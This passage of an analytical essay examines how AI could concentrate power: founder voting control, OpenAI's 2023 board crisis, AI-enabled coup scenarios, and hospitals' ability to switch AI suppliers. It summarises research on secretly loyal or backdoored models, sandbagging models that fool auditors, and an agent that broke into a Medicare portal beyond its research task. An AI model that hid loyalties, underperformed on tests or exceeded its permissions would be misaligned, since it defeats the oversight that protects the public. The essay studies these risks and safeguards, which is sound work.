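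Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected the Amodeis to the board, and preferred shareholders, mostly outside investors, elected one director. Anthropic changed this when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders now jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to cast those votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each owns a little under 2% of the company, so four founders with about 7% of the shares can outvote all the public investors. New share issues can't dilute the founders' votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the arrangement could make it harder to remove directors.

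According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly and has to elect directors who will. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, according to Fortune. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's analysis of the listing papers, concludes that the founders and the employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. The employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

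An override of this kind is useful if the trustees turn out to be foolish or corrupt, because they choose their own successors. But it also means the trust can't be sure of removing a chief executive if the other founders or the employees support him. OpenAI's directors faced this obstacle in 2023, even though the company's employees had no formal vote.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

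On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. The directors had full legal power to make both changes, and no investor had a vote on the board.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of Altman's firing minutes before the public did. It had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to use its models. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and it soon promised to hire any employee who followed them. Other investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, and some considered suing.

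The employees made the most effective threat. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees were loyal to Altman or angry about the lack of an explanation. Many also stood to lose money, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was now in doubt.

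Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever, who had all voted to dismiss him, left the board. Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, stayed, and two new directors joined. Altman had to accept an investigation by a law firm and did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

The directors still had their legal power, but they gave in because they would otherwise have controlled a company with hardly any staff. A large investor without a vote could make the employees' threat to leave believable by offering them jobs, much as a working fallback makes a regulator's threat to suspend a service believable.

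The directors were partly responsible for this because they had not prepared a successor whom the staff would accept. Mira Murati, their first interim chief executive, soon supported Altman's return. With better preparation and a full public explanation, the directors might have won. The crisis doesn't show whether they were right to remove Altman. The law firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

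When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, employees threatened to quit unless he was reinstated, although people often expect employees to use that power to restrain a powerful leader. If AI did most of their work, a dismissed chief executive would have fewer such allies, but the board would also have fewer people to warn it about him.

### When protection from investors becomes protection from correction

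Suppose the founder of the hospital supplier has 64% of the votes. Investors want him to skip a $40 million clinical trial and release the next triage model early. He refuses, and they can't outvote him, so patients are protected. A year later doctors find that the model ranks older people with chest pain too low. The investors fear lawsuits and want an independent audit, but the founder doesn't believe the doctors. He refuses again, and because the investors still can't outvote him, older patients remain at risk.

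Anthropic argues for insulating its leaders from shareholder pressure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company warned investors it might make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, it risked several billion dollars of revenue, and ordinary shareholders might have punished its leaders for that. Anthropic was still a private company then, so its new structure hasn't yet faced such a test.

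In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. A board answerable to outside investors might not have acted sooner, since those investors also profited from the time young people spent on Meta's services. But Zuckerberg's votes ensured that the shareholders who raised the subject could not force the board to act.

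Secure voting control also doesn't free a company from commercial pressure. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety, adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Yet the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It has ample cash for the $70 billion due within a year, but it can pay the rest only if its sales keep growing, which a long pause for safety would threaten.

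A company can reduce the dilemma by giving the power to resist investors and the power to dismiss the leader to different people. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried this, but Meta and SpaceX have not. It works only if those who can dismiss the leader don't owe him their positions, can find out what he is doing, and have a successor whom the staff will follow. In 2023, OpenAI's directors didn't owe their positions to the chief executive, but they lacked a successor whom the staff would follow.

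Bebchuk and Kastiel's time limit on founders' control is a weaker remedy here than in an ordinary company. It would let outside investors decide whether the founders keep control, and those investors might be the people pressing the company to release AI systems early. The limit could also take effect too late. A ten-year limit would have let Meta's investors vote on Zuckerberg's control in 2022, but one that started with Anthropic's listing would run until 2036, long after the dangers Amodei has warned about could arrive.

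## How AI could replace the people whose refusal limits power

Even a founder with most of the votes needs other people to carry out his decisions. Suppose the founder of the hospital supplier wants to hide how badly the triage model ranks patients over 70. An analyst has to leave the results out of a report, an engineer has to lock the files, and a sales manager has to mislead the hospitals. Any of them can refuse, resign or call a journalist. Fujitsu's hidden access to branch accounts became public because a former engineer testified. If AI did all three jobs, the founder might not need anyone's cooperation.

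### Why leaders need cooperation

Needing many people can make an unlawful plan very hard to keep secret. If a plan needs 200 people and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 1.8%. If it needs only ten people, the chance is about 82%. In practice, people's decisions aren't independent, since one resignation can encourage more and fear can silence a whole department.

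In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The third official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor. The refusals alarmed the public, and within two weeks the government appointed a new prosecutor.

Soldiers limit power in a similar way. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher, cites Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers facing a coup mainly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They take the radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody objects, the announcement starts to look true. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even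 when most soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know what the others think.

In established democracies, soldiers expect each other to obey the constitution, so military coups are very rare. Davidson thinks these countries are less well protected against executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. But such a leader still needs officials and police officers to go along with each step.

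### How AI could remove the limit

In a company, the change could come in four steps, each with an ordinary business reason:

1. Employees use AI for parts of their work but still see all of it.
2. One employee supervises AI that does the work of a whole team, so fewer people know the details.
3. Executives instruct the AI directly, and the company stops replacing staff who leave.
4. AI also reviews the work, checks the access logs and writes the reports to the board.

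After the fourth step, the people who give the orders also control the system that checks them. The supplier's founder could have the AI remove the results for older patients, and no analyst would know that those results had existed.

A government could take the same steps. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) lists powers that AI agents might hold in government, such as starting legal proceedings, reading tax records, deciding who receives benefits and operating drones. A president who wants to punish his opponents with tax audits now has to find officials willing to order them, but with AI he might only have to write an instruction.

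Officials also obey the law partly because they fear punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no such fear. Unless its designers make it follow the law, its main reason to obey it is to keep its boss out of trouble. The researchers call such agents "AI henchmen".

Their example is a prison warden who wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner. He forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacy withholds the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might get nothing. The law doesn't treat the AI as a person he can sue, some states are immune from such claims, and the pharmacy staff didn't know the note was false.

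Replacing employees with copies of one AI model also removes their independent judgment, because a request that gets past one copy will probably get past the others. An executive who asks an employee to break the law creates a witness, but he can reword a request to an AI until it complies, and nobody else will know unless someone reads the logs. If the model reliably refuses, however, all its copies will refuse, which no army or civil service has ever done. Whether AI limits an operator's power therefore depends largely on who decides what the model will refuse.

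### Three risk factors for a coup

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the full argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, which they acknowledge is far beyond what AI could do when they wrote. They estimate that if such AI needed no more computation than a human brain, a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. They identify three developments that would make a coup more likely.

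An AI workforce could be openly loyal to the head of an institution. A president might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had settled what they should do if his orders were illegal. Davidson says in the interview that current American law might allow this. Loyal AI in civilian offices could also help a president. Governments leave many legal powers unused because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce minor laws only against his opponents.

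AI could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group against its stated purpose. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI developers are the people most likely to arrange this. Once AI does most of a developer's research, the chief executive might be able to instill a secret loyalty without any employee knowing. Later models could inherit the loyalty, and an army might eventually buy one of those models.

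Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Developers may keep dangerous capabilities from the public for good reasons, while their executives or senior officials demand unrestricted use. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months over competitors could become very large. Someone with this advantage could use it to plan a political campaign, find weaknesses in the constitution or hack into military systems.

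These developments reinforce each other. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best research AI could give a model a secret loyalty that auditors with weaker AI wouldn't find. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on tests, so that outsiders underestimate its capabilities.

### The advantage of an operator already inside government

An outsider would have to break into a government agency's AI to take it over, but the company that operates it has already passed the security checks, knows how the agency works and will provide the next model. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers use the same AI for advice, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the rest of the military supports a coup. This serves the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, except that each officer hears the news from a source he trusts. The company that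 operates the system could send the same message without hacking it.

Government use of AI is already widespread. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The paper also reports that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These figures don't show that any operator could direct an agency's decisions, since some uses, such as shortening a clerk's letter, give the operator very little power.

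Running the model on an isolated network only partly protects an agency, because any loyalty already in the model would remain after delivery, as trained refusals do. The agency would have to find it by testing.

A head of state starts from an even better position, because he already commands the army and can choose the supplier. There is no public evidence that any AI operator or government has used AI to carry out a coup.

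### Where the premises stand in 2026

AI does a growing share of AI development. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to produce these figures, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, also from September, that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people set the priorities. Neither claim shows that a company could dismiss its researchers, and both companies have commercial reasons to make their AI sound capable.

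Developers have also begun to restrict access to their strongest models. Anthropic offered Mythos first for defensive cybersecurity, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. This is a mild form of the exclusive access that Forethought fears, but it is also close to Forethought's recommendation to give such abilities first to people who protect important systems. The danger depends on whether executives can use the unrestricted model without anyone outside their circle knowing, which is unclear from the public announcements.

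Sophisticated secret loyalties remain hypothetical. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to work persistently for someone in secret. Simpler tampering, which makes a model misbehave in response to a particular trigger, is already possible.

Several teams have tested whether auditors could find something hidden in a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models usually didn't admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied prompts. Tools that examined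 a model's internal calculations helped less.

Allowing ten guesses is generous, since a real auditor who made ten accusations would have to find out which one was true. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might do better.

A model's loyalty to one person seems harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning the model rarely exposed such a loyalty even when the auditor knew whom the model served, and never exposed it when the auditor did not know. Checking the training data worked better.

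In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether auditors could tell that a model was hiding its abilities. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. A second team, which wasn't told which two, spent 160 working hours on the models and classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two and wrongly accusing all three honest models. With permission to train the models further and another 80 hours, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

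The further training restored the hidden abilities, even with only a single correct answer. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors still couldn't tell which models had hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues note that their exercise resembles a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. The exercise involved only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't show how often real audits would fail.

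Early evidence therefore supports some of Forethought's premises: AI can do part of the research, and developers will restrict their best models. No one has yet shown that AI will surpass experts in every skill a coup requires, that one developer will gain a lead its rivals can't close, or that armies will let machines replace most soldiers. It is also unknown whether better detection methods will arrive before sophisticated secret loyalties do.

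### What stands in the way of a takeover

A company that tried to seize power would have rivals with similar AI, since even open-weight models are only about four months behind the leaders. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher with a single developer, but argues that a lead of months could be enormous once AI speeds up its own development. That argument depends on the leader pulling further and further ahead, which nobody has demonstrated would happen. Rival companies would also do less to constrain a president who buys all the army's AI from one supplier.

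The state could also stop the company by force. Police can arrest its executives, and officials can cut the power to its data centres. In June 2026 an export order from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. To resist the state's force, a company would have to corrupt or hack the army's weapons, or secretly build its own. Corrupting or hacking them would work only if the army already relied on autonomous weapons. This is a strong objection to the possibility of a corporate coup, but it barely applies to a coup by the political leader who commands the state's forces.

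Physical work is a further obstacle, because people maintain data centres, run power stations and carry weapons. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to less than $1, but robots would have to become far more capable before they could replace these people.

However, a coup may not need many robots. Davidson argues that it could succeed if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In such a crisis, military AI designed to stay out of political disputes would help whoever moved first, though designers might think that design the safest.

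Employees might notice a plot early, and they can put pressure on a company's leaders, as OpenAI's staff did when they forced the directors to take back a dismissed chief executive. Forethought accepts that building a secret loyalty into a well-known model would currently be very difficult because so much of the work needs skilled people. This protection weakens as AI takes over the work. But replacing the staff would itself be a warning sign, since a company can't easily hide the loss of its research department and former employees can still talk.

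AI also makes mistakes. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was only supposed to research medical spending. Similar mistakes by a plotter's agents might expose him, and a coup that depends on looking certain to succeed could collapse after a single visible failure. But AI also can't be relied on to refuse orders, and its mistakes matter less to a leader who removes checks over several years, because his staff can correct them.

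Together, these obstacles make a sudden takeover by an AI company unlikely with anything like today's technology. They do much less to prevent a government from gradually using AI to replace officials who might refuse its orders.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use only "law-following AI", meaning AI agents that obey the law even when their superiors tell them not to. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, the idea builds on the law of agency, under which a person who acts for someone else still has to obey the law. An AI prison warden of this kind would refuse to forge the doctor's note. Programmers wouldn't need to translate every statute into code, because current models can read and apply laws written in ordinary language with some reliability.

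Fines and lawsuits would be a weak way to enforce a requirement that AI agents obey the law, because illegal acts by AI can be hard to detect and governments are immune from many claims. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agents to be tested before deployment, and permission to use an agent in a sensitive government role to depend on the result. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress that the tests must include direct instructions to break the law.

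They choose law over the values of AI developers because developers are a tiny, unelected part of the population. Legislatures make law in public, and courts settle disputes about what it means. A model that refused only illegal orders would also partly address Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto over military decisions, because it would be applying Congress's limits rather than the company's.

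But the law permits some terrible things. A human official can refuse a lawful but cruel order, but an AI that followed only the law would carry it out. A leader who controlled the legislature could also legalise what he wanted to do. Forethought adds that putting a secret loyalty into a model may not be illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that obeying the law shouldn't be the only limit on AI.

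Courts can also take too long to rule. If a president and a legislature each claim the other is acting illegally, an AI system may have to choose which one to obey within minutes.

So far, the proposal has led to more research than rules. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes "legal alignment" as an emerging field. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic could make suppliers more cautious, because it is unclear whether training a model to refuse illegal orders would also count as manipulating it.

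### Approval by several people and audits

Requiring several people to approve an order could restore human refusal as a check on power. Forethought suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only after several officials approve the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. If each of five approvers had an independent 30% chance of refusing an illegal order, the chance that at least one would refuse is about 83%. If the president could appoint and dismiss all five, their decisions would hardly be independent, and the chance of a refusal could be far lower.

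The approvers should also belong to the state, such as a second general or a judge on duty. This would address Emil Michael's objection to officers having to call Anthropic during an operation. Approval would still cause a delay, so it suits large or unusual operations better than a decision to shoot down an incoming missile.

The same rule could apply inside an AI company. Researchers sometimes have good reason to train a model without its usual safeguards, but an employee who wanted to do so would need several colleagues to agree. Forethought wants the rule to bind the chief executive too.

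Auditors often failed in the experiments, so questioning a finished model is not a reliable safeguard. Forethought recommends that auditors also see the training data, the code and the record of who changed it. Banerjee and Aarne would add strong security during development and continuous monitoring of the model in use, because they doubt that any audit could make a buyer certain of a model's loyalty. An army could also buy from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one model would affect only some of its systems.

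### Who may change the rules

Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the model should behave, tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. But the document covers Claude's general-access models, and Anthropic also trains specialised models that don't fully fit it. Anthropic can also rewrite the document and train the next model on the new version.

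Each of the safeguards has somebody who could weaken it.

| Safeguard | Who could weaken it | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules of behaviour | The developer, by retraining the model or making a special version | Publishing the rules for every version, including internal ones |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | The developer, or a legislature that changes the law | Compulsory tests by a body the developer doesn't control |
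| Approval by several people | Whoever appoints the approvers | Appointments by different institutions |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | A developer that withholds access, or a government that controls the auditors | Several auditors with a legal right of access |

Somebody also has to decide what a rule means in an unclear case, and Forethought sees a danger in every option. If AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote the rule, they gain a power that nobody else can check. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use it to take control. If it relies on the text alone, a clever lawyer may find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing the rules on a very large number of strange and controversial cases before anyone depends on them.

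Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but it expects some to last because removing them needs another party's consent, as with the terms of government contracts. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence against this, because the government could turn to another supplier when Anthropic kept its limits. If only one supplier insists on a limit, a government has a reason to switch, but a statute would apply the limit to every supplier.

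Forethought argues more convincingly that many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity arose. A rule that forces a president to replace three judges, or a chief executive to persuade five engineers, removes that easy opportunity and gives other people time to notice. Companies and governments would find such rules easiest to adopt now, while no one knows who would gain from breaking them and developers still employ engineers who can object.

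## Keeping it possible to leave an operator

The hospital network can make it easier to leave its supplier, though it has no say in which engineers the supplier employs or what they would refuse to do. It can shorten the nine months it would need for a replacement, or prepare to manage for longer without the model.

Suppose buying a new system takes three of those months, testing it four and training staff two. A standby contract with a second supplier would remove the first three months, and a ready-made set of test cases might cut testing to one. The network could then leave in three months, soon enough to make a threat to leave believable in a dispute over an audit. But three months is too long if the supplier closes the account without notice. The network would then need a fallback it can use within minutes, such as a paper protocol that its nurses practise or a model on its own machines.

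### What a customer has to move

| Item | What the customer can usually export | What it has to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Patient records, past requests and the model's answers | Search indexes that only work with the old model |
| Prompts | The text of the instructions | Wording that suited the old model's habits |
| Fine-tuned behaviour | The training examples, if the customer kept them | The tuning itself, unless the model is open-weight |
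| Tool connections | Those that follow a shared standard | Those in the supplier's own format |
| Tests | The cases and the correct answers | The results, since a new model has to take every test again |
| Permissions | A list of who may see what | Accounts, passwords and security approvals |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a customer's own examples. If the network gave its supplier 40,000 past cases for fine-tuning, it can give the same cases to a rival, but the rival's model will learn somewhat different things from them and make different mistakes. The supplier of a closed model keeps the tuned parameters, because anyone who had them could run the model without paying. If the network tuned an open-weight model instead, it can copy the tuned parameters.

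The tests are probably the most useful thing to own. With 5,000 past cases, including many patients over 70 with chest pain, the network could test any new model overnight. The correct answers should come from what the patients turned out to have. If they came from the old model's rankings, a better model would lose marks for correcting the old one's mistakes. The network should also keep some cases secret from all suppliers, who could otherwise train their models to pass.

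### The right to switch under the EU's Data Act

In Europe, customers have had a legal right to switch since 12 September 2025, when the main rules of the Data Act began to apply. The Act, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), covers "data processing services", which include rented computing and online software. Hosted AI models probably count too, although the definition doesn't mention them. Pinsent Masons' *The New Switching Regime*, a law firm's handbook, explains that providers must remove technical, contractual and organisational obstacles to switching. A switch takes place in three stages:

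1. The customer gives notice, which the contract may not set at more than two months.
2. The provider helps with the move and keeps the service running, normally for up to 30 days. It may take up to seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible, and the customer may extend the period once for as long as it needs.
3. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

The right to extend the second stage could help a European hospital a great deal, because the supplier would have to keep the triage model running while the hospital tested a replacement. But the right protects only a customer that decides to leave. If the supplier ends the contract, the hospital has only the notice period it negotiated.

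The Act also phases out charges for switching. According to *switching charge*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, providers may charge only their direct costs until 11 January 2027 and nothing from 12 January. They may still charge for ending a fixed-term contract early. A customer that uses two providers side by side may also have to pay the cost of transferring data between them.

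Customers can't export material protected by the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets, because the Act excludes it. That exclusion probably covers the tuned parameters of a closed model. The right to export therefore applies mostly to things already fairly easy to move, and customers still have to do most of the rebuilding.

The Commission has also proposed weakening the rules. Its November 2025 amendments, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025), would exempt many custom-made services from most of the switching duties if the contract predates the rules, though the ban on switching charges would remain. A triage service that the supplier had adapted to one network's patients might qualify, even though such services are among the hardest to replace.

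### Britain's cloud investigation

A hospital that can change models may still be unable to leave the cloud service they run on. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each received up to 40% of British spending on cloud services. It also found that customers very rarely switched, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*. TechRadar's *Public procurement needs a route out of Microsoft lock-in*, an opinion piece, puts the share who switch at under 1% a year. According to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, the inquiry recommended that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them.

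The authority's board chose voluntary measures instead. CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), its decision of 31 March, describes the two companies' offer to waive their fees for moving data out. The waiver would last at least 180 days from when a customer decided to switch even one service. They would also connect their data centres directly to each other and to Google's. On 16 October the CMA reported that both companies had completely removed the fees for customers who switch. It wants them to work next on identity and access management, the systems that control who can open what. It will publish another update in spring 2027 and could still open a formal investigation.

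Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, warned that voluntary commitments are "difficult to enforce", according to The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, defended the decision as sensible and pragmatic. Customers can easily check whether a fee is gone from their bills, but it's much harder to judge whether a company has made its technology compatible enough with a rival's.

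Fees may also be a smaller obstacle than technical differences between clouds, which the French cloud company OVHcloud called the most important barrier, as Kirkwood (2026) reports in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*. A cloud is also harder to leave when staff know no other. If hardly any customers switch in the year after the fees disappear, that will support OVHcloud's view.

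The CMA has taken a firmer approach to Microsoft's office software. In October it proposed giving the company strategic market status for its business software. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. According to Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026), the proposal covers the Copilot AI assistants and Entra, which handles staff logins. The CMA was not persuaded that AI would erode Microsoft's power within five years.

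### The European Commission's cloud investigation

The European Commission is considering binding rules for the same two cloud businesses under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates "gatekeepers", large technology companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission opened its investigations on 18 November 2025 and gave its preliminary view on 25 June 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission considered both cloud services gatekeepers, even though they fall below the law's usual size thresholds. The Commission also found that a cloud company's AI tools had become a "decisive factor" for buyers.

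On 30 November, two people familiar with the matter said the Commission was set to confirm this view within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. The companies would then have six months to comply with rules on data portability and on making their services work with those of rivals. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*. Amazon argues the extra regulation could make Europe less competitive, and Microsoft says the Commission has overlooked the growth of Google's cloud.

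Microsoft has an interest in seeing its rival regulated, but it has a point. A hospital that left Microsoft for Google would keep its rights under the Data Act but lose any extra protection the gatekeeper rules gave it.

### Common interfaces, standby contracts and rehearsals

A common interface lets an application send the same request to different models, so programmers don't have to rewrite the application for each one. In its March decision, the CMA welcomed Amazon's and Microsoft's use of shared standards for connecting AI agents to their clouds. It also expected AI coding tools to reduce the work of switching, at least somewhat. But models that share an interface can still give different results. Two models could accept the same patient records and return rankings in the same format, yet differ in which patient they rank first to see a doctor.

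A standby contract should settle the price, security checks and rules for handling patient data before the network needs the service. It should also reserve computing capacity, because a failure at one large supplier can send thousands of customers to its competitors within the hour. The network might send a tenth of its cases to the second model all year and have nurses compare the rankings, to learn the model's faults before depending on it.

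A rehearsal shows whether the whole arrangement works. On a quiet morning, with extra nurses on duty, the network could send every case to the second model and time how long the switch takes. It might discover that one hospital's records don't load or that the only person with the password is on holiday. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to write and test exit plans for technology services that support important functions. A successful rehearsal also gives the current supplier reason to take a threat to leave seriously.

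### How much a second supplier improves availability

Suppose the network's supplier promises 99.5% availability, which allows up to about 44 hours of downtime a year. The network is considering adding a second supplier with the same availability, along with software that switches instantly between the two.

If the two fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025, which is about 13 minutes a year. But suppose both suppliers run on the same cloud, which is down for 0.4% of the year, and the rest of their downtime comes from their own independent faults. The chance that both are down is then c + (1 − c)p², where c is the chance that the cloud is down (0.004) and p is the chance that a supplier has failed for its own reasons while the cloud is working (about 0.001).

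| Arrangement | Availability | Time without service each year |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 99.5% | 43.8 hours |
| Two suppliers, independent failures | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
| Two suppliers, shared cloud down 0.4% of the time | 99.6% | 35.0 hours |
| Two suppliers, shared cloud down 0.05% of the time | 99.95% | 4.6 hours |

In the third row, the shared cloud eliminates about 80% of the gain. In the last row, it causes only a tenth of each supplier's downtime, yet the network is without service about 20 times longer than if the failures were independent. The network should therefore ask both suppliers which cloud and region they use, and require them to give notice before changing either.

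Slow switching also reduces the benefit of a second supplier. If the first supplier has twelve outages a year and staff need half an hour to switch each time, the network loses six hours of service a year, however reliable the second supplier is.

The calculation treats every interruption as an accident. If a supplier withdraws its service on purpose, a second supplier helps even if both use the same cloud, as long as the cloud company stays out of the dispute. But two American suppliers on separate clouds would both have to obey an American sanctions order, so the International Criminal Court could benefit more from a supplier in another country than from one in another data centre.

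### What the second supplier costs

The network would have to test two models instead of one and repeat the tests whenever either changed. If each round cost $400,000 and the second supplier updated its model twice a year, the extra testing would cost $800,000 annually. That works out to about $18,000 for each hour of outage avoided if failures are independent, but about $91,000 under the assumptions in the third row of the table. For a network that loses $50,000 an hour when triage stops, the extra testing would be worth its cost in the first case but not in the second.

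Besides improving availability, easier switching limits how much a supplier can extract from a locked-in customer. In the earlier lock-in example, cutting the network's switching cost from $12 million to $3 million reduced that maximum by $3 million a year. Tests and a standby contract that achieved this could be worth $800,000 even if neither supplier ever failed. Easier switching also reduced expected harm in Burnat and Davidson's illustrative model.

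Using a second supplier also adds security risk, which is harder to price. If each supplier has an independent 1% chance a year of leaking patient data, using two nearly doubles the risk of a leak. The program that connects the hospitals to both models may also hold the passwords to both accounts, so a thief who breaks into it could reach either one. The network could withhold real patient data from the second supplier until an emergency, but then it couldn't rehearse with live cases.

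A small clinic probably can't afford any of this alone. Several hospital networks could share the cost of testing a standby model, but each would still have to check it on its own patients and records.

### Deposited copies

Software customers have long used escrow, in which a supplier deposits its code with an independent agent. The agent releases the code to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. An AI supplier could deposit its model's weights in the same way. It would also have to deposit the software that runs the model, the instructions and filters around it, and the test results. The agent should run the deposited copy and check that it gives the same rankings as the live service, so that any missing files are found before an emergency.

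The conditions for releasing the copy matter most. A supplier that is still in business may argue in court for months over whether it has broken the contract. If the network wants to receive the copy when the supplier refuses an audit, the network has to negotiate that condition before it becomes dependent on the supplier.

The triage company can place in escrow only what it owns, which may not include the underlying general-purpose model. Frontier developers have strong reasons not to deposit their models' weights, since a thief could steal their most valuable asset from the escrow agent. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but customers have no right to a copy.

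The network would also need machines to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so just loading it would require at least thirteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Serving twelve hospitals would require more. Escrow therefore suits a small specialised model much better than a frontier model.

### Open-weight fallbacks and their risks

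The network could instead keep an open-weight model on its own servers. The four-month gap between the best open-weight models and the leading models is a poor guide to how well they would triage patients, so the network would have to test its fallback on its own cases. Suppose the supplier's model correctly ranks 95 of every 100 heart attack patients as urgent, the fallback 90, and nurses who are out of practice 80. During a two-day outage, the network should use the fallback. But if it sees 2,000 such patients a year, permanently replacing the supplier's model with the fallback would miss about 100 more of them each year.

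A fallback can also repeat the main model's mistakes. If the network trained it on the supplier's past rankings, it would probably also learn to rank older patients with chest pain too low. Training it on patients' eventual diagnoses would reduce that risk.

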